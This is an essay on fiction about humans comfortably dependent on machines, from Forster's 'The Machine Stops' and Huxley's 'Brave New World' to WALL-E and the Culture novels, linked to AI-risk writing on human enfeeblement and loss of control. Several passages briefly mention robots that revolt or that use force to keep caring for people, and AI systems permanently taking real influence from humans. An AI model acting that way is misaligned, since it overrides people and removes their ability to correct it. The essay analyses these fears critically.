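# Comfortable dependence on machines in fiction, from The Machine Stops to the Culture novels

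## What these stories have in common

Since the late nineteenth century, writers have imagined societies in which machines feed, house, heal and entertain everyone, but hardly anyone could run or repair them. E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012) are among the best known examples. Most of these works are dystopias of comfort, stories that present a society as bad even though its members are safe, well supplied and mostly content. The Culture novels are the main exception. Artificial intelligences run almost everything in the Culture, but Banks meant it as a good society, and many of his readers would happily move there.

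All these societies live in *comfortable dependence*, meaning that people say they live well but rely on machines or managers they cannot replace. A family on the thirtieth floor of a tower block lives this way to a small degree, since lifts, pumps and power lines keep the flat pleasant and nobody in the building could rebuild them. The definition excludes a prisoner, who depends on his guards but would not say he lives well, and a householder who pays a gardener but could dig the beds herself.

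An older hope that machines would free people from labour lies behind these stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Automation* gives Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward, 2000-1887* (1888) as an example, and describes modern utopian thought as very largely the history of that hope's loss. Several fears replaced it. Machines might wreck the world by exhausting it, poisoning it or supplying the weapons. People who rely on machines might become their slaves and grow machine-like themselves. People who rely on them for everything would be helpless if the machines broke down, which is the fear behind Forster's story. Stories of comfortable dependence are about the slavery and the helplessness, though in the best of them it is hard to say whether the dependence is slavery.

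### Stories in which the machines do not attack

The more familiar story about artificial workers is one in which they revolt. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), the English version of the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", is the model for it. In the first act Domin, the manager of a robot factory, promises that within ten years robots will produce so much corn and cloth that goods will cost almost nothing. He says poverty will end and people will have nothing to do but perfect themselves. Ten years later governments have turned the robots into soldiers, and the robots have organised. They kill every human on earth except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

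Most stories of comfortable dependence also start from Domin's promise, but in them it comes true. Capek touches on that possibility too. Alquist objects from the beginning that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness", and before the robots attack, Domin's wife finds a newspaper report that another week has passed without a recorded birth. When she learns that births have stopped because the robots have made people superfluous, she burns the manuscript containing the formula for making robots. The robots massacre the humans anyway, and are left with no way to replace themselves as they wear out.

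*Gnirut* (2018), a paper on human life in an autonomous world, describes two possible futures. The machines might turn out like Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films that launches a nuclear war against humanity. Or people might end up "fat and lazy, although potentially happy", like the passengers in *WALL-E*.

The second future is harder to judge because of that "potentially happy". A massacre is plainly bad, and the people in a revolt story know that they are losing something. In a story of comfortable dependence, the supposed victims would mostly say that they are fine, so a reader who disagrees has to explain what they lack and why their own opinion of their lives does not settle the matter. The remedy is also less obvious, since switching off the machines may kill the people who depend on them. Some machines in these stories do use force, notably in *WALL-E* and Jack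 Williamson's "With Folded Hands", but they use it to keep looking after people.

### Butler's servants and Wells's Eloi

The idea that people could lose their position to machines without a battle is older than the robot. It appears in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel about a traveller who discovers a hidden country. By his own account, the part he wrote first was a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote it in a remote district of New Zealand and signed it "Cellarius", and *The Press* in Christchurch printed it in June 1863. In the novel, the idea became "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that once persuaded the people of Erewhon to destroy most of their machinery.

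The treatise argues roughly as follows. Machines improve far faster than animals or plants ever did, and people do the improving for them. Engines serve people but also need people to stoke them, mend them and build their successors, and more and more people spend their whole lives at that work. The population has come to live on what the machines produce, so giving them up would mean mass death. Nobody has a good reason to stop, because every improvement makes food and clothing cheaper and the change is too gradual to alarm anyone. The machines thus become the masters of the people they served, and the treatise concludes that people should destroy the machines while they still can.

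It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed, because he was writing satire and lets a second Erewhonian author reply that machines are only limbs that people keep outside their bodies. The literary historian H. Bruce Franklin, in *Computers in Fiction*, cites the chapters as an early case of the fear that machines will evolve until they replace people. The middle of the argument is more relevant to comfortable dependence than that ending. It describes how people could become trapped through a series of sensible steps, even if no machine ever became conscious or wanted anything. But the dependence it describes isn't comfortable, since the human servants in the treatise are as busy as ever.

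H. G. Wells introduced the theme of ease in *The Time Machine* (1895). Its hero, the Time Traveller, arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, a small, pretty, childlike people who live among decaying palaces. They eat fruit, bathe, play and sleep. They have no writing and have forgotten how to make fire. When one of them, Weena, begins to drown in a shallow river, the others only watch, and the Traveller wades in and rescues her.

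In The Time Machine, the Time Traveller first explains the Eloi by supposing that humanity abolished disease, hunger, danger and toil, then decayed because nothing demanded strength or intelligence any longer. "Strength is the outcome of need; security sets a premium on feebleness", he reasons. Later he learns that this is only half the truth. A second human species, the Morlocks, lives underground among machines. He thinks they descend from the workers who once kept the upper classes in comfort. They still clothe the Eloi, apparently out of inherited habit, and they eat them. The Traveller still believes that security made the Eloi feeble, but adds that the Morlocks probably kept more initiative because machinery always needs a little thought. He warns his listeners that the whole explanation may be wrong, since he formed it after a visit of about a week.

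Later writers borrowed the Eloi from Wells but changed two things. First, their characters lose skills instead of weakening biologically. The biological weakening in Wells takes hundreds of thousands of years, since it depends on weak people surviving as well as strong ones, but skills can vanish within one lifetime of disuse or one untaught generation. Second, machines without feelings replace the Morlocks. The comfort of the Eloi began as an injustice to others, and a reader can condemn it on that ground alone. When machines do the work, that objection no longer applies, and the reader has to consider whether anything is wrong with the comfort itself.

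### The main works

The SF Encyclopedia describes "The Machine Stops" as a response to Wells's optimistic writing about the future. That description is a little odd, because Wells had already invented the Eloi in *The Time Machine*. The most important works for comparison run from Forster's story to Banks's last Culture novel.

| Work | Author and date | Who or what does the providing |
|---|---|---|
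| "The Machine Stops" | E. M. Forster, 1909 | One worldwide Machine, which supplies people in separate underground rooms |
| *Brave New World* | Aldous Huxley, 1932 | Human Controllers and their staff, who use hatcheries, drugs and conditioning (shaping people's wants in advance so that they like the life assigned to them) |
| "With Folded Hands" | Jack Williamson, 1947 | Humanoid robots, which are guardian machines: their governing purpose is to keep people safe or satisfied |
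| "The Evitable Conflict" | Isaac Asimov, 1950 | Four great computers, each managing the economy of one region of the Earth |
| *The City and the Stars* | Arthur C. Clarke, 1956 | The Central Computer and memory banks of the city of Diaspar |
| *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton (director), 2008 | The robots and autopilot of a starship |
| The Culture series | Iain M. Banks, 1987 to 2012 | Minds: conscious artificial intelligences, far beyond human ability, that run starships and habitats |

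*Brave New World* is a borderline case. Its citizens could not replace the system that breeds, trains and soothes them, so they are comfortably dependent, but that system is mainly an organisation of people. Human officials decide what the others will want, and a human Controller can explain and defend the policy. The novel belongs in the comparison because, if Huxley's world repels readers in the same way as Forster's, some of what repels them has little to do with machines.

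The Culture novels depict post-scarcity more fully than any other work on the list. Their society can produce so much that goods need not be rationed or paid for, and its people rely on the Minds at least as heavily as Forster's people rely on the Machine.

### Enfeeblement, refusal, exit and recoverability

Comparing these societies takes a few more terms, because "dependent" covers several conditions that can occur separately.

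*Enfeeblement* is the loss of human skill, knowledge and self-government through handing tasks to machines. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years and can no longer cross her own town without them is mildly enfeebled. Dependence does not always involve enfeeblement. A diabetic who relies on factory-made insulin has lost no skill, because he never knew how to make it.

Writers on AI risk use the word "enfeeblement" in different senses. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies it to people who become physically or mentally weaker through the assistance or interference of AI systems. It stresses the danger that weakened people and institutions would mishandle the hazardous technologies they had inherited, and recommends watching for decline with agreed measures of abilities such as attention span, numeracy and literacy. Rousse (2026),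 in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, explains that the computer scientist Stuart Russell is concerned with the loss of know-how, as people gradually forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks the worst loss would be the capacity to care, which means finding that something matters, committing to it without guarantees, and looking after it together with others. Caring takes practice, and a machine that settles every choice in advance removes the occasions for it.

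These meanings of "enfeebled" apply to different societies. A society of scholars who could not repair a water pump would be enfeebled in Russell's sense but perhaps not at all in Rousse's. The reverse would be true of a society of competent engineers who cared about nothing.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens the outcome to the humans of *WALL-E*. It describes the process much as "The Book of the Machines" does, as countless small acts of delegation that each look rational in isolation. It adds that people may lose the ability to tell when a machine's advice is bad, in which case they would not notice the decline either. Some delegation of this kind already happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to carry out, word for word, scripts that an assistant had written for personal decisions involving their values.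 This is evidence of delegation but not of enfeeblement, which would mean that the users could no longer do the task themselves.

*Refusal* is the power to decline a particular service or protection while remaining in the society. A patient has it when she can turn down an operation and keep her doctor. *Exit* is the power to leave the society and live elsewhere, so a door that opens onto poisoned air doesn't count. A miner has it when he can leave a company town and find work and a house in the next valley. Either power can exist without the other. A monk may be free to leave his order but not to skip the night prayers, while a citizen of a tolerant country with closed borders can decline almost anything but cannot leave.

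*Recoverability* is whether people could regain lost abilities and control if they tried. A village that has given up baking can relearn it in a few weeks if somebody still has an oven and a recipe. Control can be harder to regain than skill, because those who hold it may not return it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes, though they might keep their parliaments and formal authority. It proposes a practical test of whether people, through their institutions, can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern the machines. More automation alone does not amount to this kind of loss, which must be both extensive and permanent.

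### Two questions

Readers recoil from Forster's underground rooms but not from the Culture, though people in both depend on machines, so something besides dependence must make one life look degrading and the other benign. The difference may be whether people can refuse the machines' help, leave, or regain their independence. It may be what people do all day, or the character of the machines that look after them. A less flattering possibility is that readers are responding largely to how the stories are told. Banks gives his machines jokes and good manners, while *WALL-E* puts its humans in floating chairs.

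The other question is what these stories can teach about real artificial intelligence, now that people in the industry are arguing about the same choice. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute in November 2026 over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believes people should surrender their free will to AI systems, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Both sides can find vivid pictures in the novels and films of where that choice might lead. But the stories can't show which outcome is likely, because Forster chose to make the Machine break down and Banks chose to make the Minds kind.

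## The Machine Stops: a system nobody can repair

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where nearly everyone lives alone underground, in identical six-sided rooms. Vashti, who lives in one of them, is about five feet tall, has no teeth or hair, and has a face "as white as a fungus". Her only furniture is a motorised armchair and a reading desk. She presses buttons for everything else, including food, clothes, literature and a bath that rises out of the floor already full. She knows several thousand people, whom she hears through tubes and sees on a glowing blue plate. A worldwide system called the Machine supplies all of this, along with her air.

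Vashti's son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, asks her to visit him in person. She goes reluctantly, and he tells her that he has climbed to the surface without permission. The authorities have threatened him with Homelessness, which means expulsion into the outer air that everyone believes is deadly. She decides he is mad and goes home. Some years later the Machine begins to fail, nobody can repair it, and mother and son die together in the collapse.

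### How each service takes away an ability

Few of the services in Vashti's room would do much harm alone, but each does something that people once did for themselves, and they lose the ability once they no longer need it. Physical strength is the clearest example, since chairs carry people across their rooms and floors lift whatever they drop. On Vashti's journey, a passenger drops a book in the gangway of an air-ship, where the floor does not lift things. He feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the book where it is, and the other passengers walk over it.

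The blue plate also weakens sympathy, because it does not transmit fine differences of expression. When Kuno looks sad during a call, Vashti can't be sure that he is. She considers the picture good enough for all practical purposes. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, objects that finding out whether her son is unhappy is a practical purpose too. People who meet only on plates have also given up touching one another. When Vashti stumbles on the air-ship and an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, she is outraged, and the attendant apologises for not having let her fall.

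By this stage Vashti fears almost anything that reaches her directly. The sight of the tunnel outside her door sends her back inside, and the smell of the air-ship alarms her. When she flies over the Himalayas and Greece, she covers the window each time because they give her no ideas, which are what educated people care about. She never notices that this habit undermines what she later tells Kuno, that nobody can be living on the surface because no air-ship has detected anyone. Kuno has lain on the grass there and watched the air-ships pass, and he knows that the passengers never look out.

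Lectures move further from their subjects as the story goes on. Early on, a man who lectures on the sea puts on a respirator and goes to see it. Later, lecturers compile talks about the sea from other talks about the sea, and find them just as stimulating. One celebrated speaker advises his audience to take their ideas second-hand, or preferably tenth-hand. His own account of the French Revolution comes through a long chain of commentators, each interpreting the one before.

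People have handed what remains of their practical judgement to the Book of the Machine, a manual that tells its owner which button to press in every situation. Vashti keeps it by her bed and kisses it when no one can see. When Kuno says he found "a way of my own" to the surface, she cannot at first understand the phrase, because the Book says there is no way out without a permit. Jonsson points out that an incomplete survival manual can be useful, but becomes fatal when people treat it as complete and ignore everything else.

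Vashti can refuse some small things. She can shut out all her callers by turning a knob, and she can decline an invitation to the public nurseries. She would like a smaller bed but can't have one, because beds are the same size all over the world and a different size would mean vast alterations to the Machine. When she tells Kuno she feels ill, he telegraphs her doctor, and a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her where she lies, without anyone asking her first.

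Disuse accounts for only part of the weakness. Officials examine every infant at birth and destroy those likely to grow too strong. Forster's narrator defends the practice with heavy irony, saying that an athlete would never be happy in such a world because he would long for trees to climb and rivers to swim in. The Central Committee also refuses Kuno permission to become a father. In Wells, the Eloi weakened because nothing killed off the weak. Forster's society instead kills its strong infants, which suggests that such children keep being born and that comfort alone has not made the species feeble.

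### Kuno's climb

Kuno's escape roughly shows how much people have lost and how much they could get back. He begins by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired. This teaches him that "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot, however fast the trains are. He walks every platform up to the topmost level. Then he reasons that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts, because they still breathed outside air. He finds a gap in the tiles of a railway tunnel and trains for the climb until he can hang by his hands and hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes.

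Kuno takes a respirator, climbs an old ladder in the dark and finds a metal stopper closing the top of the shaft. He jumps for a handle at its centre. It turns, and the pressure below blows him out into a hollow in Wessex, in southern England, bleeding from the nose and ears. The outer air hurts him, so he survives by breathing the Machine's air as it pours out of the shaft and slowly fills the hollow. By evening he can climb the bank and look at the hills.

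Kuno regains muscle, a sense of distance and the habit of working things out, all without a teacher. From this and the lecturers' efforts to discourage direct experience, Jonsson concludes that the dependence is more cultural than biological. But Kuno is a favourable case because he was stronger than most people to begin with. Even so, his lungs do not recover in the time he has. *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"* (Seegert, 2010) suggests that there is nothing wrong with the air and that lungs used to the Machine have lost the capacity to breathe it. Forster never shows whether an adult could regain that capacity.

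Kuno's freedom ends when the Mending Apparatus, a system of long white worms that maintains the Machine, finds and repairs the hole he has made, cutting off his air supply. The worms then strip the hollow of everything that moves and drag him down with the brushwood and ferns. The equipment that keeps everybody alive has undone the one successful attempt to live without it, and Forster gives no sign that anyone ordered Kuno's capture.

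Before the worms take him, Kuno sees a woman in the twilight. She comes to help him, and a worm kills her. She is the first sign that some of the Homeless have survived. At the end of the story he tells Vashti that there are more of them, that he has spoken to them and loved them, and that they are hiding until the civilisation below them stops. If he is right, humanity can recover even though the people inside the Machine cannot. The only evidence is Kuno's word, which Forster's narrator never confirms. Vashti can cite the bones that lie around the exits where the authorities once expelled a crowd of rebels. She also fears that some fool will start the Machine again. Kuno is sure that humanity has learnt its lesson, but most of those who have learnt it are dying around him.

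### How the Machine fails

Two changes after Kuno's escape make the collapse harder to survive. The first is the abolition of respirators, which hardly anyone minds because sensible people had long thought it vulgar to visit the surface. Until then, anybody with a permit could go. People didn't see these visits as a way to leave, since they believed nobody could live up there, but a visit could have shown them they were wrong. Without respirators, they can no longer go up, and when the Machine fails, people in the tunnels scream for them.

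The other change is that people begin to worship the Machine openly. Some pray to the Book, others to the lifts or the blue plates, and anyone who rejects the common creed risks Homelessness. They avoid the word "religion" and still maintain in theory that the Machine is a human tool, but their worship makes them bad at recognizing its faults. When Kuno warns Vashti that the Machine is stopping, she tells a friend that the idea would be impious if it were not mad.

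Forster deliberately gives the story no tyrant. His narrator explains that the Central Committee announced these changes but no more caused them than kings caused wars. The Committee gave way to pressure from no one in particular. The society has officials and threats but nobody in charge, so the inhabitants have no one to persuade or overthrow.

Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. Its designers died long ago and left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. "The better a man knew his own duties upon it", Forster writes, "the less he understood the duties of his neighbour." This part of the story is closest to the loss of know-how that worries Stuart Russell, who cites the story in his warnings about AI. The specialists need not be stupid or lazy. A man who knows only the pumps can mend a pump, but nobody is responsible for a fault in how the pumps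 and the power supply work together.

The defects arrive gradually, and most of the responses make matters worse.

| What goes wrong | How people respond |
|---|---|
| Gasping sounds spoil the music | They complain, a committee promises a repair that does not come, and Vashti learns to hear the gasps as part of the melody |
| The artificial fruit turns mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine's rhymes go wrong | They complain bitterly, then accept it and forget |
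| Beds fail to appear anywhere in the world | They look for a saboteur to punish, until the repair committee confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending; then they sympathise and agree to wait |
| The light dims and the air turns foul | Most of them panic and pray to their Books |
| Communications stop all over the world | Many thousands die from the shock of silence, and others crawl through the tunnels trying to summon trains |

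When Vashti complains about the music, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus tells her that personal complaints to the Central Committee must go through it. It refuses to say whether anyone else has complained. Each person notices a different nuisance, and nobody can connect them. Vashti's friend hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it is in the wall or in her own head.

Then the complaints stop, although nothing has improved. People used to stinking water no longer report it, and the next fault seems small beside what they already put up with. Lanone, in *Victorian and Edwardian Virtual Reality*, quotes the critic Beatrice Battaglia, who thinks Forster's real subject is this slow, unnoticed loss of the ability to decide and act. People still complain about the beds, but only because the human body cannot adapt to going without sleep. By then the one system that could repair the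 others has broken, and nothing in the Machine can repair it.

During the panic, the inhabitants of Sumatra receive a request to familiarise themselves with the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Teaching people how the Machine works is the right remedy, and a generation earlier it might have been sensible. But by now the people are frightened and can barely walk, and they would have to learn a plant on the other side of the world that nobody fully understands.

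Vashti is giving a lecture when the communications fail, and at first she takes her audience's silence for a lack of appreciation. Then she notices that the hum of the Machine, which she has heard since birth, has stopped. Her door still works because it is on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. She opens it, looks out at the crowd in the tunnel, shuts it and sits down to wait. Kuno finds her after the light has gone. They touch and talk without the Machine for a few moments before an air-ship crashes through the city and kills them.

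### Wells's heaven and the internet

Forster later called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", a remark Lanone traces to the foreword of Forster's *Collected Short Stories*, first published in 1947. Forster did not name the heaven, and scholars disagree about which he meant. Lanone thinks it was *The Time Machine*, with its Morlocks and underground machinery, and that "heavens" was ironic. Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, proposes *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live on many levels linked by rail. Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, argues for *A Modern Utopia* (1905), matching Forster's nurseries, euthanasia and Homelessness to policies on the family, euthanasia and expulsion that Wells had recommended in earnest. Forster probably drew on more than one book, but Flaherty's case looks the best of the three, both for these parallels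 and because Wells himself saw the society in *A Modern Utopia* as a heaven.

Critics in the 1960s thought little of "The Machine Stops". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, K. W. Gransden called it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories, and Alan Wilde found it too schematic and didactic. Its reputation rose when readers began to notice its resemblance to the internet. Vashti makes video calls, has thousands of remote friends, and returns from three minutes offline to a flood of messages. In 2020 the BBC's Will Gompertz praised the story as an astonishingly accurate description of life under lockdown.

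Mark Decker, in a reading that Lanone summarises, connects the story with fears in Forster's day about falling birth rates, misguided public health programmes and cities that weakened their inhabitants. He covers details that the internet reading leaves out, such as Vashti's fungal complexion, the killing of strong infants and the committee that decides who may have children. Lanone also describes an earlier fictional video call, in a *Punch* cartoon of 1878, in which a couple at home talk to their daughter in Ceylon on a screen above the mantelpiece.

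What the story supposedly predicted has also changed with the times. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, notes that a 1966 BBC film made the story a comment on screens. Theorists in the 1990s read it as a prediction of the World Wide Web, a 2001 radio version made it about gated communities, and by 2020 it had become lockdown fiction. A story that fits so many worries can't have predicted any one of them very exactly. Even if Forster guessed right about video calls, that isn't evidence that he was right about the collapse.

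### If the Machine never stopped

Douglas Mao, in his chapter of *Utopianism, Modernism, and Literature in the Twentieth Century*, separates two complaints in the story that Forster's ending makes easy to confuse. The first is that people who depend on machines are less likely to survive, because machines break down. The second is that even if the Machine kept running, people would lose much that matters, above all closeness to one another and pleasure in their own bodies.

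If the Machine had lasted for ever, like the city in Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, there would be no catastrophe, but some of the complaint about fragility would remain. Vashti's people would be trusting their lives to a system that none of them could assess, and they would have no good reason for their confidence even if it proved correct. This problem is much smaller than the death of a civilisation, and a better design would solve it. Spare parts, trained engineers and a few people living on the surface might be enough.

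The complaint about the quality of life doesn't depend on the Machine breaking down, but it is harder to prove. Jonsson asks whether Forster has built a straw man. His society has no hunger or war, people are materially equal, and they spend their days on music and conversation, which some readers would enjoy. She thinks Forster disgusts readers partly through style, with his cold colours and static rooms, and partly by removing things that people everywhere value, such as touch and attachment to their children. The deprivation is a better argument than the style, which proves nothing, and Vashti's behaviour supports it. She is irritable and always short of time, though she has no work to do. After an unsuccessful lecture she sometimes asks for euthanasia, which the authorities refuse because deaths are not allowed to outnumber births.

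If Vashti were better-tempered, the story's case would rest on Forster's own view of what matters. Mao shows how demanding that view was by comparing "The Point of It", a story Forster published two years later. Its hero is a kind, tolerant man who works at the British Museum and raises three children, and Forster sends him to hell for living without passion, though no machine is involved. A reader who finds that verdict absurd may also hesitate over Forster's verdict on Vashti. Seegert raises a related doubt by asking why contact through skin should be more authentic than contact through a screen, since the body is itself a kind of interface. Perhaps it isn't, but a mother who can't tell whether her son is sad is missing something on any theory.

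The killing of strong infants is a separate wrong from both complaints, because it would be just as wrong if the Machine ran for ever and everyone alive enjoyed living in it. It also makes the survivors' contentment weaker evidence in the Machine's favour. The narrator excuses the killing on the grounds that strong children would have been unhappy in their rooms, which means that the people most likely to object to the Machine never grow up.

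## Brave New World: people made to want what they get

The World State in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is less wasteful than the government in Forster's story, which kills strong infants. It grows people in bottles and conditions them, before and after birth, to like the lives they will be given.

The novel takes place in the year 632 of a calendar that begins with Henry Ford's first Model T. Ten Controllers rule the world's two billion people. Much of the plot concerns John, whom Londoners call the Savage. His mother, a woman from the World State, got lost on a visit to a Reservation in New Mexico and gave birth to him there, among people who still have families, gods and old age. He grew up on their religion and a battered volume of Shakespeare. When he comes to London as a young man, its comfort horrifies him, and he argues about it with Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe.

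### Fitting the person to the job

Officials called Predestinators work out how many workers of each kind the economy will need, and the hatchery supplies the embryos. There are five castes, from the Alphas, who manage and think, down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest work. An Alpha or Beta egg grows into one person, but technicians treat the eggs of the three lower castes with X-rays, cold and alcohol until each divides into as many as 96 identical embryos, enough to staff a small factory. They also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton.

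The hatchery then shapes the embryos' tastes. It exposes future tropical workers to hard X-rays whenever their bottles pass through a cool tunnel, so they have a horror of cold by the time they leave the bottle. Future rocket engineers get more nourishment upside down than the right way up, and feel happiest standing on their heads. "All conditioning aims at that: making people like their unescapable social destiny", the Director tells his students.

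Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off a siren and alarm bells and electrify the floor. After two hundred repetitions the children will hate books and flowers for life. One student understands why Deltas shouldn't read but can't see what is wrong with flowers. The Director explains that the state used to make the lower castes love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there. They did, but they bought nothing else, because primroses are free. The state now makes them hate the countryside and love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

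This change of policy is the clearest case in the novel of officials making people want what is supplied. The Deltas who loved primroses were presumably happy, and their pleasure cost little. Officials give later Deltas electric shocks as babies because a love of primroses kept no factories busy.

Sleep-teaching handles the finer points of conditioning. Early experimenters tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but burst into tears when asked which river was the longest. Sleep-teaching works much better for attitudes, which don't need to be understood, and every caste learns to be glad it is not one of the others. Beta children hear a soft voice say that Alphas work too hard, that Epsilons are too stupid to read, and that it is lovely to be a Beta. The lesson plays 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months,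 or nearly 47,000 times in all.

By adulthood the state has little left to control. People go from work to games to the "feelies", films with sensations of touch. Sex is easy to find and something of a civic duty. When Lenina Crowne, who works at the hatchery, spends four months with the same man, a friend warns her that this is bad form. Mond thinks strong feeling develops in the time between wanting something and getting it, so the state keeps that time short. People treat any remaining gloom with *soma*, a drug that produces bliss, visions or sleep, depending on the dose, without a hangover.

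Lenina's admirer Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha, asks her if she wishes she were free. She replies, "I am free. Free to have the most wonderful time", and adds that everybody is happy nowadays. Bernard points out that the state starts teaching children that last phrase at five. Lenina may really feel happy, but her opinion of her life is poor evidence that it suits her, because the state has trained her to hold that opinion whether or not it is true.

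### Drudgery kept on purpose

Unlike Forster's Vashti, Huxley's lower castes have jobs, and work seven and a half hours a day. Mond says it would be simple to cut this to three or four, and that his Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes that he won't use. The state could also synthesise all its food, but keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer.

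The dependence in *Brave New World* therefore comes from a policy of making people who can't do without their managers, not from automation. The lower castes are like the busy servants in Butler's treatise, except that their managers have conditioned them to enjoy their servitude. They lose intelligence before birth, when a mechanic turns down the pump that supplies the embryo's oxygen, rather than later through disuse. The Controllers could raise a more intelligent generation by turning the pumps back up, but an Epsilon can't reverse the damage done to him.

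The state also holds back science. Mond bans a biology paper he considers masterly because its ideas about purpose might persuade clever people that life is for something other than well-being. He privately thinks this may be true. According to *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Huxley and Wells both believed that science could transform human life, but Wells was hopeful about it while Huxley was mostly afraid. Mond fears science too, but because it has already transformed his society and he doesn't want that to happen again.

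### Mond's defence

John meets Mond after trying to free a crowd of Deltas at a hospital by throwing their *soma* ration out of a window. The Deltas attack him, and the police calm everyone with *soma* vapour and a recorded voice that begs them to be happy and good. Mond is an unexpectedly good opponent who has read Shakespeare and keeps a Bible in his safe. He was once a physicist, and when his unauthorised research got him into trouble, the authorities let him choose between exile and a career as a ruler.

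Mond's argument starts from dependence. Two thousand million people live on what machines produce, and half of them would starve within three years if the machines stopped. Somebody has to tend the machines, and people distracted by grief, jealousy or fear of God would do it badly. The old world produced the Nine Years' War, fought with anthrax bombs, and afterward people were ready to let the government control even their appetites. The first Controllers tried force, and massacred people who preferred books or the simple life to compulsory consumption. When force failed, they turned to conditioning, which was slower but surer.

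Mond admits that *Othello* is better than the feelies and that nobody can write a tragedy in a society where nothing goes badly wrong. He also thinks there quite probably is a God. But he holds that a society can't have everything, and that happiness for all is worth more than beauty and truth for a few. When John objects that pleasure degrades people, Mond asks, "Degrade him from what position?" A contented, hard-working citizen is perfect by the World State's standard, and John hasn't given a reason to use his own standard instead.

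Mond also explains why his world looks so shabby. Contentment has none of the glamour of a struggle against misfortune or temptation, he says, and "happiness is never grand". Readers of novels usually prefer a struggle, so those who find Lenina's life repulsive may be reacting partly to how dull a book it would make.

### The Cyprus and Ireland experiments

John asks why the state doesn't make everybody an Alpha. Mond answers by describing an experiment. In the year 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, settled it with 22,000 specially prepared Alphas, gave them all the equipment they needed and left them to run their own affairs. The Alphas farmed the land badly and went on strike in all the factories. They schemed to escape low-grade jobs and to keep better ones. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors unanimously asked the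 Controllers to take over again. Mond thinks the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths of the people below the waterline, and he insists they are happier there than the ninth above it.

In the other experiment, around the same time, the Controllers put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour working day, which gave people three and a half extra hours of leisure. According to Mond, the only results were unrest and a large increase in the consumption of *soma*. He concludes that giving workers more free time would be cruel.

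Neither experiment supports as much as Mond wants it to. The state had made the Cyprus settlers for Alpha work, and Mond himself says such a man would go mad doing an Epsilon's job. Their failure may show that a society of frustrated managers collapses, but it doesn't show that equals can't share unpleasant work. The Irish had learned as children to dread being alone, and the lower castes among them to dread books. The Controllers gave them more free time but nothing new to do with it. A fair trial would have changed their upbringing as well as their hours, which would have taken a generation.

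The two experiments, both invented by Huxley, also weaken each other as evidence. The Cyprus colony collapsed because the Alphas fought over who should do the drudgery, yet the Inventions Office is full of plans for machines that would get rid of it. With those machines, the Alphas might have had much less to fight about. If Mond answers that they would have been bored instead, he is relying on the Irish result, which depends on how the state brought the Irish up.

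### The right to be unhappy

John complains that life in London is too easy. He says the state abolishes whatever is unpleasant, so nobody learns to endure it or fight it, and "nothing costs enough here". Mond offers him the Violent Passion Surrogate, a compulsory monthly dose of adrenalin with all the bodily effects of fear and rage. John says he would rather have the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin.

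Mond tells John that he is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, to go hungry and to suffer unspeakable pain. After a long silence John says, "I claim them all."

John's answer is magnificent, but he should have disputed parts of Mond's list. A climber who insists on her right to climb accepts the risk of a broken leg without wanting one. Most of the items on the list aren't even risks of what John asked for. Doctors can cure syphilis without banning *Othello*, and Mond never explains why hunger should come back if people read the Bible. By accepting the whole list, John lets Mond treat medicine and conditioning as inseparable.

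John's speech shows what he wants, not that anyone else is missing something, and his upbringing shaped those wants too. He comes from a community whose religion prizes suffering, and Mond could say that John was trained to like pain just as Lenina was trained to like *soma*. The Deltas he tried to free felt robbed. If the case against the World State rested on this conversation, Mond would probably win the argument.

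Better evidence comes from characters who accept the World State or have done well in it. Helmholtz Watson, a successful writer of slogans, feels that he has some unused power and something important to say, but can't discover what it is. Lenina likes John more than anyone she has ever known, but her only approved way to act on it is to offer him sex, which he refuses. The very conventional Director still dreams about a girl who vanished on a holiday some twenty-five years earlier. Even an Epsilon lift operator cries "Roof!" in a voice of rapture when his lift reaches the roof and the sunlight comes in, before a loudspeaker orders him back down.

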